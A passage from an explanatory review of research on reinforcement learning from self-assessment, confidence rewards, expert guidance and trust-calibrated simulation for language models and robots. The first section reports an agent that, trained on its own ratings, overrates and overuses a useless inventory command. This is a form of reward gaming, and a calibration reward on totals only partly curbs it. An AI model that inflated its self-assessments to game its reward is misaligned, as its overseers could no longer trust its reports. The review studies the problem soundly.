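In *Prospective Hindsight*, a wrong self-assessment changes how much an attempt counts, but the verifier or judge still determines whether it was good. An agent's wrong ratings can do more damage if they are the reward. *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a text game in which an agent walks through a house, finds ingredients and cooks a meal. The game gives points for a few actions, such as chopping a tomato, but none for useful preparation, such as picking up the knife.

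To fill the gaps, the agent's own language model reads the finished game and rates each action +1 or −1. Training uses these ratings as rewards alongside the points from the game. The main experiments use no expert.

Training on its own ratings led the model to overuse the *inventory* command, which lists what the agent is carrying but does not itself advance the cooking task. The model rated 81 per cent of these commands as useful, and their share of its actions rose from 8.5 per cent before training to 24.3 per cent after.

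Yao and colleagues added a reward for agreement with the game. If $p$ is the share of the task that the agent completed and $q$ the share of its actions that it rated as useful, this calibration reward is

$$r_C = 2\,\mathrm{clip}\left(1.2 - 2\,|p-q|,\ 0,\ 1\right) - 1,$$

where the clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. An agent that completes 30 per cent of the task and approves of 60 per cent of its actions gets 0.2. It gets the full reward of 1 if the two shares differ by no more than 0.1, and −1 if they differ by 0.6 or more.

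The table shows results for a model with 8 billion parameters. The last column compares the model's ratings with the researchers' labels for 764 actions.

| Rewards used in training | Task completion in new games | Ratings that matched human labels |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.2% | 67.3% |
| Game points only | 24.5% | 68.1% |
| Game points and self-ratings | 25.6% | 65.9% |
| Game points, self-ratings and calibration reward | 28.9% | 72.3% |
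| Game points and random ratings | 19.0% | 64.2% |

Uncalibrated self-ratings led to barely better play than the game's own points and made the model's judgement slightly worse. With the calibration reward, both play and judgement improved, and the inventory command fell to 14.3 per cent of actions, still well above the original 8.5 per cent. One possible reason is that the calibration reward compares only totals, so the errors can cancel out when the model rates a useless inventory check as good and a useful step as bad.

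In a separate test, Yao and colleagues started from a model that had already learned from expert demonstrations. Their method raised the model's task completion in new games from 58.5 to 62.7 per cent. The demonstrations had made a much larger difference than self-assessment did in either test.

### Confidence as the only reward

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that train a model on maths and similar problems using its own confidence as the reward, without correct answers or an expert. Some of these methods reward sharply peaked token probabilities. Others generate many answers to a question and reward those that agree with the majority.

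He and colleagues conclude that all of these methods do the same thing in the end, which is to sharpen the preferences that the model already had. A small example shows why. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and training rewards the majority answer with 1. Training usually also includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. The best policy under these two terms gives answer A the probability

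$$p' = \frac{0.6\,e^{1/\beta}}{0.6\,e^{1/\beta} + 0.4}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, this is about 0.92. A second round that starts from the new model raises it to 0.99. The model's accuracy on this question has then risen from 60 to 99 per cent if A is correct, or fallen from 40 to 1 per cent if B is correct. Its confidence is 0.99 in both cases, so training has also destroyed the information in the original 60 to 40 split.

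In their experiments, performance rose at first and later fell with every method. When it collapsed depended mainly on the starting model and less on engineering choices. An early gain is therefore poor evidence that such training is safe to continue.

They found an exception for small sets of problems, where the training avoided collapse even if all the model's initial preferences were wrong. This is probably because a model can become more certain of a few answers without changing much elsewhere. The method can therefore be used for *test-time training*, where a model adapts to the particular problems it has to solve. But avoiding collapse doesn't make the model's self-assessment reliable, because the model can still be certain of a wrong answer.

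Robots may be a harder case. Before the training in *CalVLA*, the robot's confidence was no better than chance at separating successful attempts from failures, so rewarding that confidence would not have strengthened a useful preference, at least across those tasks.

The successful methods check the model's confidence against evidence from outside the model. In the cooking game, game points showed that the agent's self-ratings were inflated, and in *CalVLA*, the robot's failed attempts lowered its confidence. A majority vote can't provide this evidence because the votes come from the same model and can share its mistakes, like the critics in an ensemble. The evidence also has to be specific enough, since a check on totals did not correct the cooking agent's inventory habit.

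For some problems, checking a solution is much easier than finding one, so an outside check doesn't always require a person or a stored answer. He et al. report early evidence that rewards from this kind of checking kept improving a model without the later collapse.

### Help from a stronger model

Of these studies, *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a comparison with a reference expert. The learner is a language model that solves maths problems, and the expert is a stronger model that uses the same set of tokens. The paper's method, MENTOR, lets the expert influence the learner's solution mostly at points where the learner is undecided.

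At each token, the method draws from a mixture of the two models' probabilities. The expert's share is

$$w = \min\left(1,\ \frac{H}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the learner's next-token distribution and $\gamma$ is a high value for the current batch. If $\gamma$ is 2 and the entropy at some token is 0.5, the expert has a quarter of the weight. Where the learner is fully decided, the expert has none. This saves the expert's help for real choices, but it also means that a learner that is firmly decided on a wrong step gets almost no help with it.

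The learner also solves each problem several times without help. A guided solution with reward $R$ then gets the training weight

$$A = \alpha\,\frac{\max(R - \bar{R},\ 0)}{R_{\text{range}}},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward of the unaided solutions, $R_{\text{range}}$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, and $\alpha$ shrinks during training. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If two of eight unaided solutions are correct, a correct guided solution has a weight of 0.75$\alpha$. If seven are correct, the weight is only 0.125$\alpha$. A wrong guided solution has a weight of zero, so the learner neither copies it nor learns to avoid it.

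Like the Q-filter, this rule counts expert help only where it does better than the learner. But the Q-filter relies on a critic's estimates, while MENTOR compares results that a verifier has checked. This is possible because a model can retry the same maths problem from the same starting point. The expert's tokens become part of the solution, so the comparison isn't query-only.

The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

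| Use of the expert in training | LLaMA3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 31.0 | 42.8 |
| Complete expert solutions | 21.5 | 31.1 | 42.8 |
| First half of an expert solution as a hint | 19.0 | 31.8 | 44.1 |
| MENTOR | 23.8 | 35.3 | 46.7 |

Complete expert solutions helped very little. Jiang and colleagues found that learners trained on them also picked up the expert's verbal habits, such as frequent use of "okay" and "wait". MENTOR's learners used "verify" and "check" more often but mostly avoided those filler words. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from discarding unhelpful guidance, because MENTOR also differs from the other methods in where the expert contributes.

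### Trust in imagined experience

A robot can't restart the world as easily as a language model can restart a maths problem, but it can practise in a learned simulator. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) describes a method, MERL, in which one network predicts the camera images that would follow a movement and another estimates progress towards the goal. The robot's policy starts from imitation learning, but MERL doesn't query an expert for actions. Its trust signal rates the simulator's predictions rather than the robot's actions, but the two are related because a robot that practises on false predictions will learn to overrate its actions.

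After each round of real attempts, the simulator replays the recorded movements from the same starting images. The algorithm measures how far the predicted images and progress differ from what really happened. A large error reduces both the share $\rho$ of imagined experience in the next round of training and the number of steps $h$ that each imagined sequence may last. Under the paper's assumptions, the total distortion from the simulator is at most

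$$K\,\rho\,h\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the simulator's error at each step and $K$ is a constant for the task. Halving both the share and the length therefore cuts this limit to a quarter. In practice, the algorithm uses an average error in place of $\varepsilon$, so the formula explains the design but guarantees nothing about a particular sequence.

MERL also rates each short stretch of imagined experience and gives the less reliable ones less influence on training. On simulated tasks with deliberate changes to the robot's surroundings, its average success rate was 79.7 per cent, 3.5 percentage points higher than that of a version that updated its simulator in the same way but had no trust controls.

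The algorithm can check the simulator against real images of recorded movements. The policy also tries new movements only in the simulator, so another network has to predict how large the simulator's error would be for those. That network learned from the recorded movements and has to extrapolate to the new ones, just as the drone's critic does when it rates an autopilot command that nobody has carried out.
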